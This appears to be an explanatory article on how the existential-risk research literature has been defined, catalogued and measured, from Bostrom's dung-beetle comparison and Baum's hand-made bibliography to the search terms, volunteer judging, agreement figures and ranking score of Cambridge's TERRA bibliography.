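# Bibliometric mapping and literature databases of existential-risk research

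## What existential-risk research is and how a literature is measured

Existential-risk research is the study of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of what people could do to prevent them. Possible causes include nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers, climate modellers, biologists, computer scientists and engineers contribute, often in the journals and vocabulary of their own disciplines, which makes it hard to survey the whole field. Since 2011 several groups have tried to list its publications, and some have gone on to measure how many appear each year, who writes them and which hazards they cover. This work requires a definition of the subject and a way to find the papers that fall under it, neither of which is straightforward.

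### Two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk", the first of the field's two main terms, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. An existential catastrophe would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons is not an existential risk under this definition, nor is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

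The definition does not specify a number of deaths. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups, and only one of them, "bangs", consists of sudden extinction. The other three cover futures in which humans or their successors survive but lose most of what they might have achieved. How much they might have achieved depends partly on values. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace Bostrom's notion of potential to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits, and to a form of utilitarianism that aims at the largest possible total of well-being. Someone who rejects both can still worry about extinction but may well define "existential" differently.

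"Global catastrophic risk" is a deliberately looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied it to any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They considered a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion too small, and one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion large enough. They left the definition vague between those points and saw no need for a cut-off. Seth Baum (2009), in a review of the book, read the upper figures as a rough threshold. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at approximately 10 million deaths for TERRA, the bibliography they run from Cambridge, and left out work concerned only with financial loss. Their paper, *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, first appeared in 2020.

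Existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. The Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the two world wars were global catastrophes by the 2008 markers, but none was existential. The 2008 book defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of "quality of life", where the 2002 paper had "potential". Definitions differ on whether the collapse of civilisation is existential. Bostrom's definition includes it only if the damage is permanent, whereas Shackelford and colleagues include it without requiring permanence. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, is closer to Bostrom and gives permanent global collapse and long-lasting world dictatorship as examples alongside extinction.

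Both definitions also cover risks that turn out to be illusory. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom calls it the first man-made existential risk because people at the time could not rule it out. A paper showing that a suspected hazard is harmless therefore belongs on a list of the literature as much as a paper that warns of one.

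Bostrom and Cirkovic asked whether such a mixture of dangers makes one subject. Part of their answer was that large asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all alter the climate by throwing soot or other particles into the air, and that many disasters would do much of their harm through social disruption. They also pointed out that somebody has to compare the risks because money and attention are scarce. These are reasonable grounds for studying the hazards together, but they don't show that the people who study them read each other's work, which a bibliometric analysis can check.

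Warnings of human self-destruction are much older than either term. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, which introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper because earlier work had mostly studied one threat at a time. Research centres followed: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (since dissolved), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

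### Catalogues, bibliographies and measurement

A literature database, or catalogue, stores a record for each publication: its title, authors and date, usually an abstract, and often the list of works it cites. The large catalogues cover every subject, so a reader interested in existential risk has to search them. A bibliography lists works that somebody has selected, by a stated rule or by personal judgement. A bibliometric analysis measures a set of records, for instance by counting papers per year or by tracing who cites whom. In practice people combine these tools, so errors in one carry over to the others. A book missing from a catalogue will not appear in a search of it, and will therefore be missing from any bibliography or analysis based only on that search.

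Shackelford and colleagues complain that earlier bibliographies of the field had no transparent search strategy and no clearly stated inclusion criteria, so nobody could repeat the work or see where it was biased. Ordinary search engines have the same fault, and the team behind TERRA points out on the project's website that a search engine's algorithm is hidden and may give different results to different users. However, a well-read compiler can list a privately printed report that no catalogue holds, and Shackelford and colleagues themselves recommend using their bibliography together with others.

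Two catalogues matter most for this field. Scopus is commercial and concentrates on journal articles. It was the only one the TERRA team's software could query automatically, and the team warns that it lacks many of the field's books, including the astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*. OpenAlex is free and open. According to comparisons collected in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), it covers a wider range of open-access journals than Scopus and is more balanced across disciplines, especially in the social sciences and humanities. Its records are less precise about document type and weaker on authors' institutions. Neither catalogue systematically covers reports on research centres' own websites or posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the argument takes place.

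When OpenAlex creates a record, it also drops every reference to a document that it does not itself index, which is probably the more serious gap for bibliometric work. Scopus keeps such references as secondary entries. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of the catalogue's strengths and limitations, gives the example of an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex lists five. It also reports that, for 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references, about a fifth fewer than the 727 million in Scopus.

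### Four ways to relate publications

Most maps of a literature rely on references. In an invented example, a literature has four papers. Ito writes about volcanic winters in 2005, and Marsh writes about grain stores in 2008. In 2020 Okafor and Lind publish a paper on growing food without sunlight, and in 2021 Lind and Reyes publish one on trade after a nuclear war. The two recent papers both cite Ito and Marsh but not each other.

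| Relation | What it links in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | Each recent paper to Ito and to Marsh, four links in all | Which earlier work did a paper draw on, and who took it up later? |
| Co-citation | Ito to Marsh, with a strength of two, because two later papers cite both | Which older works do later authors treat as belonging together? |
| Bibliographic coupling | Okafor and Lind's paper to Lind and Reyes's, with a strength of two, because they share two references | Which papers draw on the same sources? |
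| Co-authorship | Lind to Okafor and Lind to Reyes | Who works with whom? |

Co-citation counts can grow for as long as people cite the papers, so co-citation favours established works, and a paper that nobody has cited yet has no co-citation links. Bibliographic coupling depends only on the two papers' reference lists, which are complete on the day of publication, so it is better suited to mapping current research. Jehn and colleagues chose it for this reason. They used fractional counting, which gives less weight to references that many papers share. Direct citation would leave the two recent papers in the example unlinked, though they plainly have a common background. Co-authorship would connect them through Lind, but would miss a rival team doing the same work in another country.

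Suppose Marsh's contribution is a book that OpenAlex does not index. The catalogue drops the reference from both recent papers, and their coupling falls from two to one. If Ito's work is missing as well, the two papers look unrelated. A field that relies on books and institute reports will therefore seem more fragmented in such data than it is. Jehn and colleagues name missing or incorrect reference lists as one reason why some relevant documents had no link to the rest. None of these links implies agreement, since Lind and Reyes might have cited Ito to refute him.

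### Precision and recall

Before anyone can map a set of papers, somebody has to select them, and two figures describe how well the selection went:

precision = relevant papers selected ÷ all papers selected

recall = relevant papers selected ÷ all relevant papers

If a catalogue holds 1,000 papers, 100 of them relevant, a narrow search might return 120 papers, of which 60 are relevant. Its precision is 60/120, or 50%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. A broader search might return 400 papers, of which 90 are relevant. This raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 22.5%, leaving the reader 310 irrelevant papers to discard instead of 60. Which search is better depends on the purpose. The narrow search suits someone who wants a few things to read this month, but it misses 40% of the relevant papers, which is too many for a full review of the evidence. The share of papers classified correctly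 would be a poor measure here, because a search that returned nothing would still classify 900 of the 1,000 papers correctly.

Precision is easy to check by reading the search results and counting the relevant ones. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many relevant papers exist, including those that nobody found. Researchers usually measure recall within a set of papers that people have already labelled, which can overstate it because the set may be missing relevant papers. For example, if the narrow search above finds 60 of the 100 relevant papers and a computer program then picks out 45 of those 60, the program's recall is 75%, but the recall of the whole procedure is 45%.

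### Using the terms and bearing on the subject

All this assumes that someone can say which papers are relevant. The easiest alternative to judging each paper is to search for the field's own terms, but every count made this way covers a different set of papers from those that bear on the subject. Jehn and colleagues set out to cover research that uses either "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger.

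Some papers use the field's terms but have little to do with existential-risk research. "Existential risk" can mean the danger that an illness poses to one patient or that rising seas pose to one community. "Global catastrophic risk" causes fewer problems, since hardly anyone outside the field uses it. Other papers use a term in its proper sense, but only in passing. Shackelford and colleagues require more than a mention. Under their scheme, the bibliography should include a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact.

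Work can also be directly about existential risk without using the words. In 1983, nineteen years before Bostrom's paper, Sagan wrote that nuclear war carried "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". Shackelford and colleagues therefore do not require either phrase, and their search terms include "doomsday" and "end of the world". Such broad terms also bring in novels and theology, which people then have to remove.

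The omissions are unlikely to be random. A search for the two phrases probably misses the most research in established fields with their own vocabulary. Jehn and colleagues found that most research on nuclear war has no bibliometric connection to the rest of their dataset, although nuclear weapons did more than anything else to start the field. The phrases entered use in 2002 and 2008, so the search will also find very little earlier research on the same subjects, and part of any later growth may be existing lines of research adopting the new terms. For example, a volcanologist who adds "global catastrophic risk" to an abstract raises the count by one, even if the research is the same as it was ten years earlier.

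## Bibliographies compiled by hand, 2011 to 2015

The complaint that scholars neglect human extinction is about as old as the field. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk", Bostrom wrote that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly, but he gave no figures. A similar comparison, with figures and a different insect, appeared in 2013. By then Seth Baum had compiled a list of publications, partly to show that the literature was larger than people supposed.

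### Counting dung beetles

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes a bar chart of the number of papers that Scopus listed in August 2012 for each of four phrases: "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". "Human extinction" had the fewest. The bars are not labelled with counts, so readers can only estimate them from an axis that runs to 1,000. Another version of the chart used "snowboarding" instead of "star trek", and presumably many other phrases would have worked as well.

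Bostrom thought it striking that less important topics got so much more attention. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called this "a bit high-handed". A more serious problem, which Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote, is that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks. He considered work on existential risk as such, or on human extinction in general, to be rare, and cited four examples. The chart therefore covers only this general literature, and only the part of it that uses one particular phrase.

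A search for "dung beetle" is also likely to miss fewer relevant papers, because people who write about dung beetles usually call them that, whereas people who write about the end of humanity may prefer "doomsday" or "human survival".

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much depends on such choices. On 4 February 2019 the writer searched Google Scholar for work published since 2018. The search for dung beetles returned 1,830 results and the search for "human extinction" returned 449, a ratio of about four to one. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the second search raised its count to 940 and cut the ratio to about two to one. Adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised the count to 1,180. The writer then excluded results that Google Scholar listed only as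 citations. This cut the dung beetle count to 1,080 but hardly changed the count for the longest risk search, which was now the higher of the two.

The lead disappeared when the writer checked a sample of the papers. The beetle papers in the sample were all about dung beetles, but many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk, including physics papers matched by the gamma-ray terms. The writer concluded that dung beetles still had more papers than existential risk, which is probably right for academic papers on extinction in general. But as the post also points out, governments and others outside academia probably spend far more on preventing extinction than on dung beetles, and counting papers doesn't measure that spending.

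A count of one phrase can show that few papers in a given catalogue used it by a given date, and repeating the same search later can show whether the phrase is spreading. It does not measure the size of the literature. Shackelford and colleagues answered Bostrom's beetle comparison by citing their own search for TERRA, which found a literature they describe as voluminous and growing exponentially. They used many more search terms than Bostrom and did not count papers on beetles, so both claims could be true.

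### Baum's 115 entries

Baum (2011) compiled *Bibliography* partly to show that the literature was not as small as people believed. In his introductory note, dated 12 July 2011, he wrote that people often underestimate how large it is, perhaps because it is spread over so many unconnected places. He also wanted to give researchers a common resource and help unify the field.

Baum defined global catastrophic risk as the danger that some event would seriously damage or destroy civilisation worldwide. He listed general works on it, covering ethics, methods and comparisons across hazards. He left out analyses of single hazards unless they clearly bore on others. This rule excludes most research on nuclear winter, pandemics and asteroids, and no title on the list mentions artificial intelligence. Baum tried to be comprehensive within these limits, but assumed he had missed some works and asked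 readers to send them in.

Baum gave no breakdown of the entries. A new count gives 81 items in journals, 13 in newspapers and magazines, 10 books, 8 working papers or unpublished pieces, 2 reports and 1 book chapter. A few could be classified differently, such as a news item in *Science* counted here as a journal item. The 81 journal items divide as follows.

| Journal | Entries | Where they come from |
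|---|---|---|
| *Futures* | 20 | 12 from one special issue on human extinction in 2009 |
| *World Futures* | 4 | All from one issue in 2003 |
| *Chicago Journal of International Law* | 4 | All from one issue in 2006 |
| *Mind* | 4 | Three issues, 1992 to 1999 |
| *Philosophical Quarterly* | 4 | 1990 to 2003 |
| *Risk Analysis* | 4 | 2003 to 2010 |
| Seven journals with two entries each | 14 | Including *Nature* and *Space Policy* |
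| 27 journals with one entry each | 27 | Including *The Lancet* and the *Cornell Law Review* |

Baum was right that the work was scattered. The 81 items come from 40 journals, two thirds of which appear only once. Yet a quarter of the items come from just three journal issues. A single issue devoted to extinction can add a dozen papers, enough to matter in a list this short. Thirty of the 115 entries date from 2009, but the apparent surge that year disappears without the twelve from *Futures*.

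Three writers account for more than a quarter of the list. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote 13 entries, the futures researcher Bruce Tonn (who co-edited the *Futures* issue) 11, and the philosopher John Leslie 8. Most of the papers in *Mind* and *Philosophical Quarterly* are about the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer from our place in the order of human births that humanity may not have long left. Philosophers debated the argument vigorously, but it had little to do with how any particular catastrophe might happen or be prevented.

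Baum admits that whether 115 publications is a lot is a matter of opinion. The total includes five book reviews, four of them of Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, and three articles in *Slate* about how the United States might end. Without the reviews and press articles, 98 entries remain for the years from 1974 to 2011, or fewer than three a year. That is closer to Bostrom's view than Baum's note suggests. However, only 13 of the 115 titles contain the phrase "human extinction", so a title search for Bostrom's phrase would have missed nearly nine tenths of the list. A search of abstracts would have found more.

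### From 115 entries to 178

An enlarged version of the list, the Global Challenges Bibliography, appeared in February 2015 as an appendix to Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum by then directed, compiled it. It has 178 entries, none later than 2013, so it was already more than a year out of date when it was published.

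The appendix describes the search. The compilers began with works they already knew and followed up the reference lists. They then searched databases, mainly Web of Science and Google Scholar for scholarly work and Amazon and the New York Public Library for popular books. They looked for later works that cited the ones they had, and for eight keywords: "existential catastrophe", "existential risk", "global catastrophe", "global catastrophic risk", "greatest global challenges", "human extinction", "xrisk" and "infinite risk".

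The compilers then screened the results, first discarding those that used the search terms in another sense. "Existential risk" sometimes meant a threat to a business or a country, and "human extinction" appeared in research on memory, where extinction is the fading of a learned response. From the remaining results, they kept works of general interest and dropped those on specific hazards.

"Global catastrophe" was the most productive search term. It returned many results with relatively few false hits, and researchers from several backgrounds used it. "Existential risk" was common among people who studied artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies but rare among those who studied environmental risks. A count based on that phrase would therefore probably understate environmental research, even if someone carefully removed the false hits.

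The compilers kept to general works because they judged the literature on specific hazards "far too voluminous to catalogue", since it includes much of the research on climate change, energy, nuclear weapons, infectious diseases and biodiversity. This largely reconciles Bostrom's complaint with Baum's reply, because both were discussing a small body of general work that excludes most research relevant to human survival. On the project's website, CSER, the Cambridge centre that runs TERRA, hopes that people working together could catalogue the literature on specific hazards, but concedes that a catalogue too long for anyone to read would be of limited use.

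An entry-by-entry comparison shows that the update's compilers kept 114 of Baum's entries, dropped an unpublished draft by Bostrom, and added 64 entries. Journal items rose from 81 to 112, press and online articles from 13 to 27, and books from 10 to 23. The searches of Amazon and the library probably explain some of the growth in books.

The additions also give a rough estimate of Baum's recall. About 20 of them date from 2010 or earlier, so he could have listed them in 2011. They include the 1955 Russell-Einstein manifesto, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's 1993 *Nature* paper on humanity's future prospects, and Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* essay on dangerous technologies, "Why the future doesn't need us". Baum's list had 110 entries from the same period. If the 2015 list were complete, he would have found about 110 of 130 works, a recall of 85%. The true figure is surely lower, because the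 update started from his list and both compilations may have missed the same works.

The compilers did not strictly apply their rule against papers on single hazards. The 2015 list includes a paper on inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia but leaves out most other work of that kind. Baum co-wrote that paper, and he wrote or co-wrote six of the 64 additions. This is to be expected when compilers start with the work they know, but it makes the list an uncertain guide to who matters in the field.

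### Other languages and other boundaries

Every title on both lists is in English. A French counterpart, the Bibliography of Collapse, belongs to a movement called collapsology. Obsant, a French-language website, describes collapsology as a current of thought that emerged in the 2010s about the possible collapse of industrial civilisation. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens popularised it in 2015 with their book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse").

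Two of the movement's founders, Yves Cochet and Agnès Sinaï, define collapse as an irreversible process that leaves most people unable to get basic needs such as water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost from legally regulated services. The definition sets no minimum death toll and does not require that humanity lose its long-term potential, so a bibliography built around it will have a different scope from Baum's. It may also have to be much longer, since Servigne and Stevens's book alone has 429 references, more than twice the number of entries in the Global Challenges Bibliography.

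The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also published lists of their own work on their websites. Such lists can include technical reports that journal catalogues miss, but they are organised by employer, not by subject. Even combined, they would omit research done outside the two institutes.

### How well hand-made lists work

Shackelford and colleagues complained that the Global Challenges Bibliography, the French bibliography and the centres' own lists had unclear searches and inclusion rules. The complaint also applies to Baum's original list, since his note explains what he wanted to include but not how he searched for it. It seems too harsh on the 2015 version, whose compilers named their databases, keywords and the order in which they screened the results.

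Nobody could repeat the 2015 search exactly. The compilers did not report how many results they found or rejected, or when they ran each search. They also did not define "general interest", and another team would start out knowing different publications. Shackelford and colleagues still called the resulting bibliography the most systematically collected one on the subject that they knew of, and they based TERRA's search terms on its keywords.

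A compiler can also find works that a catalogue search may miss. Of the 178 entries, 66 are books, press articles, working papers or other non-journal items, which Scopus covers poorly. A person can also recognise a relevant paper that lacks the usual terms, such as "A safe operating space for humanity" (*Nature*, 2009), which is on both lists. If an environmental scientist and a philosopher share no vocabulary but one cites the other, a compiler can follow the reference, whereas a search for the philosopher's terms may miss the environmental scientist's work.

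The drawback is that the list depends on what a few people have read, in which languages, and how long they keep working on it. This matters little to a newcomer who wants to know where to start, for whom 178 chosen works are probably more useful than thousands of search results. But the list is a poor basis for calculating the field's growth or the share of work on each hazard. Its rule against single-hazard studies would be enough to invalidate the shares, and the growth figures would partly reflect how well the compilers remembered work from the 1980s.

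## How TERRA searches for papers and has people judge them

The team behind TERRA wanted a bibliography that depended less on what its compilers happened to have read. Shackelford and colleagues published their search terms and rules for judging the results, and shared the judging among dozens of volunteers. A neural network trained on the volunteers' decisions suggests new papers, but according to CSER's *About*, a paper joins the bibliography only if a person agrees that it is relevant.

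### The search terms

The team began in 2017 with the keywords of the Global Challenges Bibliography. They searched Scopus for these keywords in titles, abstracts, author keywords and reference lists, then checked which of the bibliography's entries the search had missed. If Scopus held a missing entry, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every suitable keyword was too general. They then searched again with the longer list and have kept repeating that search to pick up new publications.

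The final list has 29 terms. TERRA searches for eight of them in reference lists as well as in titles, abstracts and keywords: "catastrophic risk", "existential risk", "existential catastrophe", "global catastrophe", "human extinction", "infinite risk", "xrisk" and "x-risk". This set differs slightly from the eight keywords in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. It drops "greatest global challenges", adds "x-risk", and shortens "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk", which also matches papers on hurricane insurance.

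The other 21 terms apply only to titles, abstracts and keywords. Some are popular words for the end of the world, such as "apocalypse", "doomsday" and "doom". Others concern survival ("human survival", "survival of humanity") or collapse ("collapse of civilization", "global collapse", "historical collapse"). The list ends with "global disaster", "existential threat" and "catastrophic harm". Shackelford and colleagues don't say which missing entry led to which term, but some of the links are easy to guess, because the older bibliography includes a journal feature called "Critical Perspectives on Historical Collapse" and a *Lancet* article called "Threats to human survival".

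Searching the reference lists helps find papers that don't use the field's vocabulary. A paper on grain reserves that contains none of the 29 terms will still match if it cites Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, because the book's title contains one of the eight phrases. The method is therefore more likely to find papers that cite the field's own works.

The search terms don't include names of individual hazards, such as "nuclear winter", "pandemic", "asteroid" or "superintelligence". The team left these out because, like the older bibliography's compilers, it thought the literature on single hazards was too large to cover. CSER planned separate searches for each hazard, but TERRA's website still describes those bibliographies as "to be announced".

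Several of the added terms are ambiguous. Astrophysicists use "global collapse" to describe how a gas cloud collapses as it forms stars. In medical research, "survival of human" is usually followed by "cells". Haselwimmer (2020), in *Concept Mapping for CSER’s “TERRA” Project*, found a cluster of 1,050 search results about cell biology, medicine and cancer, none of which had "relevant" votes from two reviewers.

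Checking the search against an existing bibliography was sensible, but it could only reveal missing papers that the earlier compilers had found. Shackelford and colleagues also don't report how many entries the first search missed, or how many they gave up on because they couldn't find a specific enough keyword. Either figure would have given some idea of the search's recall.

### What counts as relevant

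A paper qualifies if it is explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk. It must also discuss such a risk itself, assess one, discuss a strategy for managing one, compare several, or make a philosophical argument that bears on them, for instance about the value of future lives. Studies of art, fiction and religious works don't qualify.

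Climate change is the hardest case, because most papers about it concern serious harm that falls short of a global catastrophe. TERRA's rule is to include a paper only if it is about catastrophic climate change on a global scale. This would exclude a study of falling wheat yields in one region but not a study of whether warming could cause harvests to fail on every continent. Many papers fall in between, and the threshold of about 10 million deaths is hard to apply when an abstract gives no death toll.

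Disaster management causes a different problem, because relevant and irrelevant papers might both have the words "global" and "disaster" in their abstracts. A paper on how governments might cope with a global disaster belongs in the bibliography, but one on a global response to a local disaster, such as an international relief effort after an earthquake, does not.

The third difficulty is passing mentions. Authors often describe something, perhaps soil or biodiversity, as essential to human survival without discussing human survival further. For these cases, the team offers a "more common-sense criterion", which is whether the paper is really about existential or global catastrophic risk. This is reasonable, but it leaves much of the decision to readers, who will judge borderline papers differently.

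### Fifteen classes of risk, ten in use

Volunteers also tag each paper with the kinds of risk it covers. The team drew up fifteen classes in four groups, according to the cause of the catastrophe, and used ten of them.

| Group | Classes in use | Classes not in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological collapse | Climate change; ecosystem failure | Toxic pollution |
| Societal collapse | War or terrorism | Behaviour change, such as people deciding not to reproduce; totalitarianism |
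| Technological collapse | Artificial intelligence; biotechnology; other science or technology; system failure | None |
| Non-anthropogenic risks (those that humans do not cause) | Biological disaster; cosmic disaster; geological disaster | Alien intelligence; simulation shutdown |

Nuclear winter belongs under war or terrorism, although its effects are climatic. A natural influenza pandemic is a biological disaster, but papers about genetic engineering and synthetic biology go under biotechnology. Ecosystem failure covers only harm caused by biodiversity loss, so crop failure after a volcanic eruption doesn't count. "System failure" refers to technological systems, such as the electricity grid, the internet and food supply chains. Papers can have more than one tag. CSER suggests that an accident with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, might go under both "other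 science or technology" and "climate change".

Classifying papers by cause works less well for research on responses that would help in several catastrophes. A method of growing food without sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a super-eruption, so a volunteer could reasonably give a paper on it three tags or none.

The lack of a tag for totalitarianism matters more than the lack of one for the end of a simulated universe, because permanent world dictatorship is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. The bibliography can still include a paper about such a dictatorship as generally relevant, but anyone who counts papers by tag will find no research on the subject.

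### The volunteers

CSER's call for volunteers, *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (25 October 2017), asked for help with a database of 8,590 papers. The team also recruited through Facebook and Twitter and at a conference workshop in Cambridge in April 2018. Anyone could take part, and the team offered co-authorship of the 2020 paper to everyone who assessed at least 500 publications by 31 August 2018.

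Fifty-one people assessed at least one publication, and 19 of them assessed at least 500 each. Eight of the 19 worked at CSER. The project's openness brought in people the centre hadn't known before, but the 19 made most of the assessments, at least 9,500 between them and probably many more.

Each volunteer saw titles and abstracts in random order and marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant. They were told to skip a paper when uncertain and to lean towards inclusion when ambivalent, a distinction that must have been hard to apply. Skipping uncertain cases probably raised the measured agreement, since people were most likely to disagree about the papers they skipped. Leaning towards inclusion reduced the risk of missing a relevant paper but let in more irrelevant ones. CSER's *Key concepts* later acknowledged that volunteers had sometimes been too permissive, especially at first. The centre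 has since clarified the criteria and removed some mistakes by hand.

The results on 31 August 2018, ten months after the call, were as follows.

| Publications | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the database | 12,635 | |
| With at least one assessor | 10,001 | 79% of the database |
| Relevant according to at least one assessor | 2,313 | 23% of the 10,001 |
| With at least two assessors | 5,961 | 47% of the database |
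| Of the 5,961, relevant according to at least one assessor | 1,722 | 29% of the 5,961 |
| Of the 5,961, relevant according to at least two assessors | 628 | 11% of the 5,961 |

The database grew by about 4,000 papers in those ten months. That is far more than could have been newly published, because the search found only about 600 papers from a typical recent year. Shackelford and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the database's growth can't be taken as growth of the field.

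The downloadable bibliography includes every paper that at least one person marked as relevant. This rule favours recall over precision, and it makes a paper more likely to be included the more people assess it. The table allows a rough check of this effect. Subtracting the papers with two or more assessors leaves 4,040 papers with a single assessor, of which 591 (15%) were marked as relevant. Among papers with two or more assessors, 29% had at least one vote in favour. The bibliography can therefore grow as volunteers keep assessing papers, even if nobody publishes anything new.

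Requiring two votes would cut the 1,722 papers to 628. That would remove many mistakes, including some that Haselwimmer found, where a single reviewer had tagged a paper that did not appear to be about existential risk. It would also remove good papers that only one reviewer had voted for.

### How far the volunteers agreed

The team measured agreement separately for each paper. If all the assessors chose the same label, agreement was 100%, and if they split evenly, it was 50%. The team gives no formula for other splits, but presumably the figure is the share of assessors on the larger side, so a vote of three to one gives 75% and the lowest possible score is 50%.

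Average agreement was 56% for the 1,722 papers that somebody had called relevant, and 87% for all 5,961. The gap is a matter of arithmetic. The other 4,239 papers had only votes of "irrelevant", so each of them scores 100% by definition:

(1,722 × 56% + 4,239 × 100%) ÷ 5,961 = 87%

Most of the search results were plainly off the subject, and the volunteers easily agreed that papers about cancer cells, for example, were irrelevant. They agreed much less about which papers belonged in the field. Shackelford and colleagues report that for each person who called one of the 1,722 papers relevant, about one other person called the same paper irrelevant.

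Even 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because people who label most papers irrelevant will often agree by chance. If two volunteers each marked 15% of papers as relevant at random, their average agreement on this measure would be 87% over all papers and 54% over those that at least one of them marked as relevant. These are almost exactly the published figures, which are not corrected for chance.

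The volunteers nevertheless agreed more often than they would have by chance, so they evidently shared at least a loose idea of the subject. Two people marking papers at random would both choose "relevant" for only about 130 of the 5,961 papers, whereas 628 papers received at least two such votes from the volunteers. Some of those papers had more than two assessors and so more chances to receive two votes, but random voting by larger groups would also have produced many more papers with a single vote in favour than the team found.

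Agreement also varied by class of risk. The average was 56%. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74%, and was also significantly above average for artificial intelligence, climate change, biological disaster and cosmic disaster. For the other five classes (ecosystem failure, geological disaster, system failure, war or terrorism, and other science or technology), it did not differ significantly from the average. A difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a class with few papers, so this doesn't show that people found all five harder to judge.

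Shackelford and colleagues offer three explanations for the pattern. The first is that some risks define the field more than others, in which case they warn against marginalising the rest. The second is that the distinctive risks are bigger. The third is that the pattern comes from the volunteers, who were not a random sample of the world's existential-risk researchers. The data can't separate these explanations, but the third seems hard to dismiss because CSER staff made up eight of the 19 most active assessors, and people who work together are likely to have similar ideas about what their field covers.

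Agreement may also differ for a more mundane reason. An abstract about engineered pathogens often makes the scale of the danger clear, whereas one about war or terrorism could concern anything from a single bombing to a nuclear exchange. If so, the differences in agreement reflect how easily people can judge scale from an abstract more than which risks are central to the field.

### The trend from 1978 to 2017

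The team also plotted the number of papers by year of publication. They describe the number of search results as growing exponentially, but the trend lines in their figure are quadratic. The published equation for all search results simplifies to approximately:

papers per year = 12 + 0.393 × (year − 1977.5)²

This gives about 12 papers in 1978, 177 in 1998, 354 in 2007 and 625 in 2017. Growth is slower than exponential because the doubling time lengthens. The number of papers doubles in the nine years from 1998 to 2007, but takes more than twelve years to double again. The annual growth rate falls from about 9% in 1998 to 5% in 2017, even though each year's increase is larger than the last.

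The figure therefore shows only that the annual number of search results rose a great deal over forty years and that the rise became steeper. The growth may still have been exponential, since a quadratic curve can pass close to exponential data, but the paper reports no exponential fit to compare with the quadratic one. The counts also don't adjust for the growth of Scopus itself. Shackelford and colleagues note that other fields report similar growth, so some of the increase may reflect the expansion of academic publishing.

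The number of relevant papers grew more slowly than the number of all results. Its trend line starts near zero in 1978 and reaches roughly 130 in 2017. These counts are too low because volunteers had not yet assessed a fifth of the database. They saw papers in random order, though, so the shape of the trend should be about right. In 1998 the line for all results was rising by about 16 papers a year and the line for relevant papers by 3.5. By 2017 the lines were rising by 31 and 5 papers a year. Relevant papers made up about 22% of the annual increase in 1998 and 17% in 2017.

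Shackelford and colleagues found this falling share surprising and possibly concerning, since it means reading more abstracts to find each relevant paper. But it isn't evidence that researchers were losing interest in existential risk, because the share would also fall if cancer researchers published more papers on the survival of human cells, or if journalists' and politicians' talk of "existential threats" spread into academic abstracts.

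More strangely, the number of publications appeared to rise rapidly after 2000 and then fall rapidly after 2010, and the paper doesn't explain why. Delays in adding new papers to Scopus might lower the count for the last year or so, but hardly for a period that began in 2011. Both trend lines miss the drop because they keep rising to 2017. If the drop is real, neither the exponential nor the quadratic curve describes the final years, and it would be unwise to use either to forecast the size of the literature.

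### The ranking

TERRA orders its bibliography by a simple score:

score = votes for "relevant" − votes for "irrelevant"

If two papers have the same score, the one with more total votes comes first. Four invented papers illustrate the effects.

| Paper | Relevant | Irrelevant | Score | Share in favour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 56% | 3 |
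| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 4 |

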